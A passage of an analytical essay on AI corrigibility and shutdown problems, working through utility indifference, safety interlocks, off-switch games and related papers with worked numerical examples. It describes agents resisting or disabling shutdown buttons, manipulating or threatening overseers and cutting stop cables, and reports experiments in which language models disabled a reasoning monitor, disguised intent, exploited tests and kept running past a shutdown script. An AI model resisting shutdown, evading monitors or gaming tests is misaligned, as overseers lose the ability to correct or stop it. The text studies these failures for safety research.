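The argument needs premises about both the agent's model and the true environment. For $P_A$, the agent has to think of the signal hypothesis, give it enough weight and recognize that it is worth testing. For $P_E$, there has to be a way to seize the signal, and the agent has to succeed despite people trying to stop it. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* lists among the paper's assumptions that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal one in any game it is possible to win. Without premises like this, the argument shows that the agent has an incentive to tamper, but not that it would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food, as described in the University of Oxford's *future ai could present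 a serious danger to humans*.

Cohen and colleagues discuss several possible solutions, including short planning horizons, imitating people and risk aversion, but have concerns about each. Current-reward-function optimization avoids the ambiguity only if the reward function comes from somewhere other than the signal. If developers train the reward function on human approval, the approval data may again fit both hypotheses.

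A more basic objection, raised in Hear This Idea's interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, is that trained systems may not optimize reward. Training uses reward to adjust a system, and the result might do whatever earned reward in the past without predicting reward. Langlois and Everitt give this some support, since several of their algorithms don't maximize reward when someone overrides the algorithms' actions. But those algorithms ignore only the overrides. If switching a number on the rocks-and-diamonds grid raises later rewards, Q-learning can learn to switch it like any other useful move.

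Experiments can now test whether language models predict their evaluators. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) gives models coding tasks and separately scores whether their written reasoning assesses the solution's correctness and whether it predicts what the evaluator will accept. In direct probes, training models to follow instructions and satisfy human raters appears to strengthen their ability to model the evaluator. Safety behaviour can partly prevent that ability from leading to reward hacking, so a model that rarely exploits its evaluator may still be able to predict it well.

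## Does indifference to a stop button keep the button working?

If an agent starts tampering with its reward, people may want to switch it off. Almost any objective gives the agent a reason to resist, since it can't pursue the objective once it is off. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a person who guards an AI with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy it at the first sign of defection. The AI could take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, so Armstrong considers making it indifferent to detonation.

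Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, worked this idea out for an agent with a shutdown button. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists attempts to correct it or turn it off. The programmers have one utility function for normal operation, $U_N$, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down, $U_S$. They want to combine the two into a single function $U$ that meets five desiderata:

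1. $U$ gives the agent a reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It gives the agent a reason to build sub-agents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes $U_N$.

In the paper's informal description, a corrigible agent should also repair a broken shutdown button, or at least tell the programmers about it. The five desiderata omit this requirement. They concern the agent's reasons for acting, and therefore its own predictions, $P_A$, but whether the button works is a fact about the environment, $P_E$.

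### The correction term

In the model, the agent takes an action $a_1$, makes an observation $o$ that may show that the button was pressed, and then takes a final action $a_2$. The programmers could give the agent a fixed reward for shutting down after a press. But if the reward is too low, the agent will give up other reward to prevent a press, and if it is too high, the agent will give up other reward to cause one. It might even do something harmful to make the programmers press the button.

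Utility indifference replaces the fixed reward with one that adjusts to the agent's prospects:

$$U(a_1,o,a_2)=\begin{cases}U_N(a_1,o,a_2)&\text{if } o \text{ shows no press}\\ U_S(a_1,o,a_2)+f(a_1)&\text{if } o \text{ shows a press}\end{cases}$$

$$f(a_1)=\mathbb E[U_N\mid\text{no press};a_1]-\mathbb E[U_S\mid\text{press};a_1].$$

If the agent expects 10 from running normally and 2 from shutting down, the correction is 8, and it expects 10 either way.

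Both expectations use a distribution $p(o;a_1)$. Soares and his co-authors introduce it as a distribution that the agent *has*, then describe it as the probability that the agent *will* make an observation, so one symbol stands for both $P_A$ and $P_E$. The indifference result needs only $P_A$. If the agent uses the same mistaken predictions to calculate the correction and to plan, it still expects the same utility whether or not the button is pressed.

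The result would fail if the programmers calculated the correction from $P_M$ themselves and then held it constant. Suppose they set the correction at 8, and the agent later comes to expect 12 from running normally. A press would now leave the agent 2 worse off, so it has a reason to prevent it. Soares and colleagues make the same point with an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery.

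*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) shows how delicate a fixed balance of rewards is. In a simulated car factory, an agent earns 2 for each petrol car until people press a button to end petrol production, and it can divert some capacity into lobbying for an earlier or later press. When each electric car made after the press earned exactly 2, the agent did not lobby. At 1.5 it lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one.

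### How an indifferent agent bets

Because the correction makes the two cases equal, the value of an action reduces to

$$\mathbb E[U;a_1]=\mathbb E[U_N\mid\text{no press};a_1].$$

Before any press, the agent therefore behaves exactly like a $U_N$-maximizer that believes nobody will press the button, even though it may know that a press is likely. An observer who tried to infer its beliefs from its choices would get them wrong.

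This leads the agent to make strange bets. In the paper's example, $U_N$ is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the coin expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. If the button isn't pressed, the coin must have landed heads, so the agent values this plan at 10 and builds the arm. The arm removes the bad outcomes from the average the agent uses, but doesn't change how the coin lands. Building it violates the third desideratum. By the same reasoning, the agent would remove a device that presses the button on heads, which violates the second.

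The agent also won't give up anything to preserve its ability to shut down. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Even if $U_S$ severely penalizes machines that keep running after a press, the agent will not spend any time making them stop, because the correction fully offsets any loss under $U_S$. Soares and his co-authors prove that it prefers even the smallest gain under $U_N$ to any improvement in shutdown. They conclude that utility indifference does not solve the problem.

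The shutdown theorem applies to an agent that *observes* a button press. If the button's cable is broken, the agent doesn't observe the press and keeps running.

### Interlocks that the plan leaves out

Holtman later proposed a safety-interlock agent, which needs no correction term to become indifferent. Like Holtman's other agents, it acts in a learning world and plans in a separate planning world. Three interlocks can stop it: a button, a time limit, and a cap on the expected utility of its plan, which guards against a sudden increase in its power. In the learning world, any of them switches the agent's mode from "go" to "stop", after which it does nothing.

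The planning world has no such mode. People there can still press the button, but the agent carries on regardless, so it has no direct reason to stop them. This is the basis of Holtman's reply, described earlier, to the objection that a smart enough agent would remove its interlocks.

The reply holds no matter how good the agent's predictions become, but it rules out only one reason for interfering with the button, and Holtman concedes there are others.

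Suppose the agent's goal is to make paperclips. It may predict that threatening people will get it more of them, and that its threats will work better if it first blocks access to the stop button. The button has no effect on the agent in the planning world, but the people there may still act as if it does, and people who think they can stop the agent have less reason to give in. If the agent predicts that people would always reach the button first, it has no reason to try. If the plan looks extremely promising, its expected utility may exceed the cap and stop the agent before it begins. The agent is dangerous between these two cases. A better model of people could make the problem worse by letting the agent predict that the threat would work, so a version of the objection about smart agents still applies.

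The parts of a safety device can also have other uses. Holtman describes another agent, with a terminal through which people can update its reward function. The agent is indifferent to the terminal's signal, but it may still want the terminal for scrap metal. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and supplying cheaper scrap nearby. This works only if the agent's learned model includes the cheaper scrap, and the designers can influence that model but not set it directly.

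An agent may also damage an interlock without any motive to do so. Errors in its model may lead it to choose a plan that damages the interlock as a side effect, or a random exploratory action may cause the damage. Holtman says that many techniques can reduce these risks but none can provably reduce them to zero.

### A short cut across the cable

A simple example distinguishes failures of indifference from failures of the agent's model. An agent can choose between two routes to its destination. The shorter route gives it one more unit of utility but crosses the stop button's cable, and the true probability that taking this route cuts the cable is 0.3.

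| Agent | Believed risk of cutting the cable | Expected gain from the short route | Choice | Actual average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent, with a correct model | 0.3 | 1 | Crosses | 1 |
| Penalty of 10 for cutting, with a correct model | 0.3 | $1-3=-2$ | Goes round | 0 |
| Penalty of 10 for cutting, believes there is no risk | 0 | 1 | Crosses | −2 |

The indifferent agent's model predicts the risk to the cable, but the agent takes the route anyway because its objective gives no value to a working button. It is not trying to disable the button and would take the same route if the cable were somewhere else. If it makes five such trips, the chance that the cable survives them all is $0.7^5$, or about 0.17. Improving the agent's model would not help, since the model is already correct. The designer has to change the objective, as the penalty does.

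The agent in the last row has the better objective but the wrong model. It believes the risk is zero, so even a penalty of a million would make no difference, and the model has to change. If the agent instead believed the risk was 0.05, a penalty above 20 would also be enough, but the designer would have to know how wrong the agent was to choose the penalty.

A designer who saw only that an agent crossed the cable could not tell which failure had occurred, but it would help to add the penalty of 10 and watch again. If the agent was merely indifferent, it would change its route. If it kept crossing, it must estimate the risk at less than 0.1.

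Holtman's proposal for protecting an agent's computer also depends on the accuracy of the agent's model. Sensors around the computer detect intruding objects, and if the agent sets them off, it incurs a penalty 200 times the most it could gain by tampering. With a 1% chance of detection, the expected penalty is twice the largest possible gain, so the agent has no reason to tamper. But if the agent mistakenly puts the chance at 0.4%, it expects to lose only 0.8 times that gain and may tamper. A much larger penalty would deter tampering despite bigger errors, but Holtman warns that the agent might then build elaborate defences around the sensors, which could endanger bystanders.

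### What Holtman's proof assumes

Holtman's 2020 paper, first written in 2019, contains a proof that a redesigned indifferent agent is corrigible under certain conditions. The new correction term compares two futures from the current state $x$ at the moment of the press:

$$f_c(x)=V_N(x)-V_S(x).$$

$V_N$ is the value of keeping the normal reward function, and $V_S$ is the value of switching to the one that applies after the button is pressed. In the car factory, the agent with this correction stopped lobbying at every level of lobbying power that Holtman reports for it.

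The new term also removes the condition "given no press", which is undefined for an agent that is certain a press is coming. In another simulation, the agent could give up a sure 10 cars for a chance at 20, and an arm would press the button if the agent lost. An agent with a correction based on that of Soares et al. gambled even when its chance of winning was 0.3. Holtman's agent ignored the arm and gambled only when its chance of winning was at least 0.5.

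The central results say that the agent makes the same choices as a normal agent before the press and the same choices as a shutdown agent afterwards. They rest on several assumptions:

- The agent knows the exact transition probabilities $p$ of its universe, including how people will behave.
- Its sensors measure what they are supposed to measure.
- Its best actions leave its reward function intact, and nothing else changes that function.
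- Neither the rewards nor the physics of the universe depend on which reward function the agent has installed.

The third assumption excludes what Holtman calls hostile universes. In one, a magical cat offers the agent extra petrol cars for deleting its correction term. The agent refused four cars but accepted six.

The first assumption makes $P_A$ equal to $P_E$. Holtman proposes relaxing it by replacing $p$ with a learned estimate, $p_L$, and says that the proof remains valid if the estimate is internally consistent enough. This is plausible for the central results, because they compare the choices of two agents. If both agents use the same $p_L$, their choices can match even if $p_L$ is badly wrong. But the results then describe only what the agent chooses, and its choices may have very different effects in the real universe than $p_L$ predicts.

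The second and third desiderata, about preventing and causing presses, need more than this. Holtman tested actions that pressed or disabled the button and also changed car production slightly. The agent left the button alone when these actions lowered production by 1%, but pressed or disabled it when they raised production by 1%. The short cut across the cable gives the agent a similar gain. Holtman therefore tells designers to make sure that interfering with the button always uses up resources. For a learning agent, this loss has to be in $p_L$ as well as in the world, because the agent will ignore a loss that is missing from its model.

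An agent's false beliefs can also create a new reason to misbehave. The correction subtracts $V_S$, so the agent gains by making $V_S$ look smaller. Holtman found that it could do this by building a device that would sabotage electric-car production if it detected the shutdown reward function alone in the agent's computer. That situation arises only inside the calculation of $V_S$, so the sabotage never happens, but the agent gets a larger correction and starts lobbying for the button to be pressed early. Shielding the computer would stop any real detector from working, but an agent with a flawed model of physics might still believe that its detector worked, and so find it worth building. Holtman's improved design calculates $V_S$ in a way that makes such a detector logically impossible.

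In an online discussion of the paper, the alignment researcher Alex Turner objected that it seemed to cover corrigibility only in a narrow sense, for an agent with a known environment and a known ontology (the set of concepts its model uses to describe the world). In that case, a designer could find the event "someone pressed the button" in the model and make the agent indifferent to it. Turner said that nobody knows how to pick out such things robustly in general.

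Holtman answered that engineers routinely do this for simple signals such as stop buttons, even when the agent has learned its model. They can test the system under its operating conditions and then keep those conditions from changing. Turner asked how the agent would distinguish a person pressing the button from a rock falling on it. Holtman replied that it doesn't have to, because any press should stop it. Turner also doubted that people would survive testing a sufficiently advanced system, or be able to keep its environment from changing. Holtman suggested confining it to a factory with physical barriers and human overseers who have a kill switch, and said the aim was to lower the risk, since nobody could eliminate it.

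Holtman's answer is convincing for the signal itself, which can be a single input of 0 or 1. Keeping the signal connected requires more of the agent's model, because a penalty for cutting the cable works only if the model represents the cable and predicts what will cut it. This limitation applies to the kill switch in the factory and to any other stop button.

### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

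Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts by giving the agent the option to refuse shutdowns and other changes to its goal at no cost. An agent that can simply refuse has no reason to spend resources on blocking the signal. Hudson then changes the reward so that the agent doesn't refuse either. For an action $a$ in state $s$, let $a_0$ mean taking the action and refusing updates, and $a_1$ taking it and accepting them. The new reward is

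$$R_C(s,a_i)=Q_G(s,a_0)+\delta\cdot\mathbb 1[i=1],$$

where $Q_G(s,a_0)$ is the total future reward under the original goal $G$ if the agent refuses updates, and $\delta$ is a small bonus for accepting them. The agent receives this reward as soon as it chooses the action and does not plan for later rewards. An agent that accepts an update therefore gets the reward it would have expected from refusing, plus the bonus.

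In practice, the agent has to predict $Q_G$, often for a future that will not happen because the agent will accept the update. Hudson's theorems use one transition function for both the prediction and the environment. Part of the result still holds however wrong the prediction is, because accepting always earns $\delta$ more than refusing for the same action.

But the agent could still choose to block the signal. Suppose a direct route to its target is worth 10, and a detour to disable the shutdown signal reduces this to 9. An agent that knows it can refuse the signal takes the direct route. Now suppose it expects a signal half the time and wrongly believes that half its refusals would fail. It puts the chance of reaching the target directly at 0.75, so it values that route at 7.5 and takes the detour, disabling the signal even though it would have been willing to accept it.

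The transformation does not protect the cable from an agent with a correct model either. The shortcut is worth one more unit under the original goal, so the transformed agent takes it. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may prevent its own shutdown as an unintended side effect, and notes that even actions that block updates without any loss to the agent are not strictly discouraged. Designers therefore have to attach at least a small penalty to interference, as Holtman proposes.

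Hudson tested the transformation on a grid where the agent had to cross two tiles, each with a 0.9 probability of shutting it down. The agent was supposed to accept shutdown from one tile, the legitimate one, but could disable either by pressing a button. With both tiles active, the transformed agent accepted the legitimate shutdown in 89% of 64 training runs, close to the maximum possible, while no other version did so in more than 10%. Agents with no option to refuse disabled the legitimate tile in 62.5% of runs. In a second grid, an agent with a large reward for accepting updates did about as well as the transformed one, but it often ignored ripe fruit next to it to go and trigger an update. Hudson trained and tested the agents in the same kinds of environment, so these experiments did not examine what happens when an agent is wrong about what will break the signal.

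Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. Hudson told them in the prompt that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the prompt told the models to pass the tests and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal instead, that rate fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. The models still tried to exploit the tests 92% of the time, and the monitor caught nearly every attempt.

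## Does uncertainty about human goals make an agent accept shutdown when its model is wrong?

Indifference methods give an agent a fixed objective and adjust its payoffs so that it loses nothing when someone presses the shutdown button. Another approach leaves the agent uncertain about its objective. If a person knows the right objective and the agent doesn't, the person's attempt to shut the agent down is evidence that it is about to do something bad. An agent designed to pursue what the person wants then has a reason to allow the shutdown.

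Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this idea into a small game. A robot is considering an action that is worth $u$ to a human, and only the human knows $u$. The robot can act without consulting the human, for a payoff of $u$; switch itself off, for a payoff of 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to maximize the human's utility, so both get the same payoff.

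### Why an uncertain robot waits

A perfectly rational human allows the action if $u$ is positive and presses the switch if it is negative, so waiting yields $\max(u,0)$. Whatever $u$ is, this is at least $u$ and at least 0. Averaging over the robot's beliefs gives

$$\mathbb E_A[\max(u,0)]\ \ge\ \max(\mathbb E_A[u],\,0),$$

where $\mathbb E_A$ is an expectation under $P_A$. The inequality is strict if the robot thinks $u$ could be positive and could be negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value.

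Suppose the robot gives $u=5$ probability 0.6 and $u=-5$ probability 0.4. The expected value of acting is $3-2=1$. If the robot believes the human will press the off switch exactly when $u=-5$, waiting is worth $0.6\times5=3$, so it waits. If it believes the human will press with probability 0.5 whatever $u$ is, waiting is worth $0.5\times1=0.5$, so it acts.

Between these extremes, let $q$ be the probability, in the robot's model, that the human makes the right call. Waiting is then worth $3q-2(1-q)=5q-2$, which exceeds 1 when $q$ is above 0.6. This threshold equals the probability the robot gives the good outcome. In general, when the possible gain and loss are equal and the robot gives the good outcome a probability $p$ of at least 1/2, it waits exactly when $q>p$. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes the choice as depending on the agent's confidence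 in its own decision and in the human's.

Both confidences belong to $P_A$. The human's real reliability determines only what happens next. If the robot's 0.6 is correct, the four combinations are:

| Robot's belief about the human | Real human | Robot's choice | Value the robot expects | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Perfect | Waits | 3 | 3 |
| Perfect | Random | Waits | 3 | 0.5 |
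| Random | Perfect | Acts | 1 | 1 |
| Random | Random | Acts | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, the robot defers, but the human would have been better off if it hadn't. In the third, the supervisor is perfect, but the robot ignores them and gives up an average of 2. A better supervisor would not change the robot's choice unless the robot knew the supervisor was better.

The notation in "The Off-Switch Game" hides the difference between the robot's model and the true environment. It sets the robot's initial belief equal to the distribution from which $u$ is drawn, and uses a single policy $\pi^H$ both for what the human does and for what the robot expects the human to do. The paper shows that a robot certain of $u$ finds waiting optimal if and only if the human is rational. When the model and the environment are separated, the condition is that the robot *believes* the human is rational. A robot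 that is certain $u=5$ and believes the human has a 1% chance of error values waiting at 4.95 and acting at 5, so it acts. It does so even if $u$ is really −5 and a perfect human would have stopped it. The paper leaves the effects of a misspecified model to future work.

In the robot's model, the human's press must also give information about $u$. If the robot treats the press as independent of $u$, waiting never beats the better of the other two options.

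For a robot whose belief about $u$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the paper derives the exact advantage of waiting over the next best option:

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb E\!\left[\tfrac{d\pi^H}{du}\right]-|\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi^H$ is the probability that the human allows the action, so the derivative measures how strongly the human responds to $u$, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules what the robot would have done alone. Greater uncertainty and a more responsive human both favour waiting. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool has little uncertainty about its task, and the toddler is unresponsive to $u$. The authors agree that the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

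In the paper's simulations, a designer can strengthen the robot's incentive to wait by making it more uncertain than its evidence warrants, but the robot is most useful on average when the spread of its beliefs matches the true Bayesian posterior. Extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from.

Uncertainty is therefore not enough by itself. The robot that expects random presses is uncertain about $u$ and still disables the switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that, with a boundedly rational human, uncertainty is *necessary* for the robot to leave the switch alone.

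### Two reasons an uncertain agent might not defer

Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) gives two reasons why an agent uncertain about human preferences might still not defer. It might not value learning, and it might not be certain that it would learn people's actual preferences.

The first concerns the agent's decision rule. The off-switch theorem assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility, which trained systems may not do. Suppose the human is right with probability 0.7. For the robot above, waiting has the higher expected utility, 1.5 against 1. But the chance of getting the full 5 is 0.42 if the robot waits and 0.6 if it acts, so a robot that maximized only that chance would act.

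The second reason is the case of $q$ below 1, where the robot may well be right. *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts Milli and colleagues' result that an agent inferring a human's underlying preferences can do better than one following literal instructions when the human is not perfectly rational. So an agent with a good model should sometimes disobey. But an agent that trusts a bad model will disobey in the same way, and nobody can tell the two apart by the disobedience alone.

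Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note as a limitation that the human's press is the only source of information about $u$ in their game. If there were other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn about $u$ from them, and only then decide whether to act.

### A sign error in the reward function

Programmers can also give an agent the wrong set of possibilities to be uncertain about. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines this problem in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the kind of assistance game that includes the off-switch game.

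In Carey's example, the human's reward depends on a parameter $\theta$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action gives $2-52\theta$ and a safe one gives 1. The risky action is therefore slightly better than the safe one if $\theta=0$ and much worse, at −50, if $\theta=1$. The human knows $\theta$ and recommends an action, but the robot decides which one to take. In 10% of cases, the programmers have made a sign error, so the robot believes that the risky action gives $2+52\theta$.

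The faulty robot is uncertain about $\theta$ and has the right prior over it. But it expects the risky action to yield 2 or 54, both better than 1, so it takes that action whatever it believes about $\theta$. It also expects a rational human to always recommend the risky action, so it can only interpret an objection as a mistake. The robot is faulty and $\theta=1$ in 5% of cases, which contribute −2.5 to the human's average payoff. The other 95% can contribute at most 1.9, so the human loses on average no matter what they recommend.

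Carey then adds a shutdown option after the risky action has begun but before the damage, and tries several repairs.

| Patch | What it achieves | What it fails to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Offer shutdown as one more recommendation | Nothing for the faulty robot | It ignores the instruction |
| Hard-code obedience to a shutdown instruction | The human recommends the safe action and shuts down any robot that takes the risky one, for an average of 0.9 | If there is a route around the point where shutdown is possible, the faulty robot takes it |
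| Add a large reward for shutting down | The faulty robot shuts down | So does the working robot, for an average of 0 |
| Pay for shutdown whatever the robot expected from carrying on at that point | The faulty robot shuts down if the detour costs it a little | It takes the detour if the detour pays a little, for instance because it can reuse the button's parts |

A subtler reward would equal the value the robot expects from avoiding shutdown altogether. The robot would then be indifferent, which would leave its choice undefined. A rule to break ties by deferring would make it defer whenever shutdown was possible, and people would lose the benefit of its autonomy.

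The earlier theorems don't cover these cases because they assume that the robot's posterior is correct. The faulty robot has a posterior over $\theta$, but its formula for the reward is wrong for every $\theta$ that matters. Realizability therefore fails for the reward function, and learning about $\theta$ will not correct the error.

Milli and colleagues proposed a test for such errors. The robot obeys for a fixed number of steps, then checks how well its model predicted the human's recommendations. If the model predicted them badly, the robot defers from then on. Carey describes a faulty robot that passes this test. The human repeatedly recommends a good action over a bad one, but the robot's model treats the two as a single action, which the robot always carries out in the bad way. Because the human appears to recommend that one action every time, the robot rates its predictions as perfect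 and never stops taking the bad action. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will permanently ignore instructions to shut down.

Carey's alternative is a small, separately verified module that watches for shutdown commands and overrides everything else. Whether it works depends on its code and wiring rather than on the robot having sensible beliefs about people. The robot must still have no incentive to remove the module, and some small incentive to keep it, even when its reward function, prior or list of actions is wrong. Carey thinks such a system could be described in the CIRL framework but does not construct one.

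### How confused would the agent have to be?

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues roughly that an agent would have to be badly broken to carry on after people had emphatically told it to stop. He is responding to a theorem of Thornley's, which says that agents that prefer the results of staying on will prevent the shutdown button from being pressed. Thorstad objects that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on risks catastrophe, and an agent that updates on it may come to prefer shutdown. Anyone who predicts resistance even after such a request must assume, and defend the assumption, that agents will be badly confused about human preferences and morality or largely unconcerned with them.

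How an agent updates on a shutdown request depends on its assumptions about when people make one. Suppose an agent gives catastrophe a probability of 0.001 and a utility of −1,000, and otherwise expects 5 from carrying on. The expected utility of carrying on is about 4. If the agent believes that people request shutdown in 90% of catastrophic cases and 1% of harmless ones, a request raises the probability of catastrophe to about 0.083. The expected utility of carrying on falls to about −78, and the agent stops. If it believes instead that requests are equally common in both cases, a request doesn't change the probability of catastrophe. The expected utility of carrying on is still about 4, and the agent resists. The two agents care equally about catastrophe and differ only in this one belief. A mistake in that belief, like a sign error, is much narrower than the phrase "badly confused" suggests.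 Thorstad is right that the theorem alone doesn't imply resistance, but an agent that cares about people won't necessarily comply either.

How common such errors will be is an empirical question, and the evidence so far comes from low-stakes settings. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models solved a series of maths problems and learned partway through that their next request for a problem would run a shutdown script. Three of the thirteen models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, kept answering questions between 88% and 95% of the time. A prompt asking them to comply cut this to 2%, 0% and 72% respectively. A team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining that the way to shut down was to keep requesting problems. The resistance therefore looks more like a wrong model of what people wanted than a settled goal of staying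 on, but compliance still depended on the wording. *The Veto Variable* makes the more pessimistic conjecture that agents with settled goals will be more common in practice than agents with well-calibrated uncertainty, though it acknowledges rival views.

### When the human knows less than the agent

Even an agent with a perfect model may bypass the human if each of them knows something the other doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give both players private observations. In their main example, a human wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether its code is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

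| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the human's best reply is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of $(-1+5)/4=1$. In the best pair of policies, the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, for an average of $(3-1+5)/4=1.75$. The assistant therefore bypasses the human half the time, even though the human is perfectly rational and both players want the same thing.

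Garber and colleagues prove that if the human's observation contains everything relevant in the assistant's, some optimal policy always waits for the human's decision. If instead the assistant's observation contains everything relevant in the human's, some optimal policy never waits. They also prove that better informing the human can make the assistant wait less.

A variation on the example shows how. Suppose the human's computer is an old model, new model A or new model B, with equal probability, and the payoffs are:

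| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | −2 | −2 |
| **New model A** | 3 | 5 |
| **New model B** | 3 | −4 |

Suppose first that the human knows only whether the computer is old or new. The best plan is for the assistant always to ask and the human to agree if the computer is new, which gives an average of $7/6$. Now suppose the human can tell model A from model B. If the assistant still always asks, the human will agree only on A, because on B the code is as likely to lose 4 as to gain 3, and the average is $8/6$. But if the assistant runs legacy code without asking, the human knows that any question is about modern code, and so agrees on A and refuses on B. This raises the average to $9/6$. In this example, the best plan has the assistant ask less often when the human is better informed.

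All this assumes that the structure of the game is common knowledge, so bypassing the human is best for the human. That may no longer hold when the assistant is wrong about its own information. If its check mislabels modern code as legacy in the file-deletion game, the assistant runs the code without asking and crashes the computer whenever it is version 1.0, even though the owner would have refused.

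### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a safety property by what the agent does and what comes of it, leaving its incentives out. Their running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It could steer a conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or agree to stop and then open a new chat window. They call an agent shutdown instructable if its policy $\pi$ meets three conditions:

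- Obedience: if the human requests shutdown, the system and any subagents it has created do shut down, $P^\pi(S=0\mid \mathrm{do}(H=0))=1$.
- Vigilance: the human requests shutdown whenever carrying on is worse on average than stopping, given what the human can observe, $\mathbb E^\pi[U\mid \mathrm{pa}^H]<\mathbb E^\pi[U_{S=0}\mid \mathrm{pa}^H]$.
- Caution: stopping does no harm on average, $\mathbb E^\pi[U_{S=0}]\ge0$.

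Here $U$ is the human's utility, $\mathrm{pa}^H$ is what the human observes, and $U_{S=0}$ is what the utility would have been if the system had shut down. Caution rules out an agent that makes itself so indispensable that switching it off would do unacceptable harm.

Together, the conditions guarantee that the human's expected utility is at least 0. When carrying on would be worse than stopping, the vigilant human asks the agent to stop, and the obedient agent does. In all other cases, carrying on is at least as good as stopping. Expected utility is therefore at least as high as if the agent always stopped, and caution ensures that stopping has an expected utility of at least 0.

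This protects people only if all three conditions hold under $P_E$. Obedience covers the machine and whatever it has set running, so an agent that believes it has shut down is not obedient if a copy of it is still running on another server. Caution concerns what the world would be like without the agent. Vigilance concerns the real human, and it is demanding. Someone who sees a normal-looking dashboard and lets the system run is not vigilant if cases that look like this average −2, however reasonable the decision seemed. The agent shares responsibility for this condition, since a manipulated user may stop being vigilant. None of the three conditions involves $P_A$, so an agent with absurd beliefs could satisfy them.

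The accuracy of the agent's model matters again when someone tries to build such an agent. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximizes reward subject to the three conditions, but concede that applying it directly would require both an accurate model of the environment and the human's true utility function. A designer who had that utility function could simply have the agent maximize it.

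One example suggests a more modest lesson. A human wants one of three options, and the agent can manipulate the human before hearing their request. In one model of the human, manipulation shifts each request to the next option on the list. In another, it has no effect. A CIRL agent that favours the first model manipulates the human and then corrects for the expected shift. The agent averages more than 2/3 if it favours the right model, but −2/3 if it favours the wrong one, which is worse than the 0 from shutting down. An agent that leaves the human alone and does as they ask averages 2/3 under either model, because its policy doesn't rely on the belief that might be false.

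### Five utilities in strict priority

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) builds deference into the agent's objective, so that deference no longer depends on what the agent thinks of the human. It uses the partially observable game but also lets the agent send messages to the human. The agent maximizes $\sum_i\alpha_iU_i$, a weighted sum of five utilities whose weights fall steeply enough that the safety terms outweigh the task.

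| Utility | What it rewards | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| $U_1$, deference | Waiting scores 1; acting unasked or switching itself off scores −1 | The agent's own move |
| $U_2$, switch preservation | Leaving the predicted chance of a successful shutdown unchanged | The agent's posterior |
| $U_3$, truthfulness | 1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | The true state and the agent's observation |
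| $U_4$, caution | Leaving the predicted values of a set of other goals unchanged | The agent's posterior |
| $U_5$, task | The human's task utility | The true state |

According to Theorem 1, every optimal policy waits, leaves the predicted chance of shutdown unchanged, tells the truth, has no impact by the measure in $U_4$, and otherwise pursues the task. To prove that they wait, Nayebi takes any policy that sometimes acts unasked or switches itself off, and replaces those moves with waiting. This raises the deference term by $2\alpha_1$ and lowers the other terms by at most $2\alpha_3+\alpha_4+2B\alpha_5$, where $B$ is the largest possible task utility. The designer chooses $\alpha_1$ large enough that the gain exceeds the loss.

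Unlike the original off-switch result, this step holds even when the agent's model of the human is wrong. $U_1$ depends only on the agent's move, so an agent that thinks the human presses at random still waits. Whether waiting helps still depends on the real human. In Nayebi's example, the overseer always approves an action worth −2 when stopping would have been worth −1, so the human gets −2 even though the agent is fully corrigible.

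The other parts depend more on $P_A$. $U_3$ refers to the true state, but the agent can only maximize the average of $U_3$ under its own beliefs. With correct beliefs, it can always get the full score by staying silent or reporting only what it observed, but an agent that is certain of something false will assert it.

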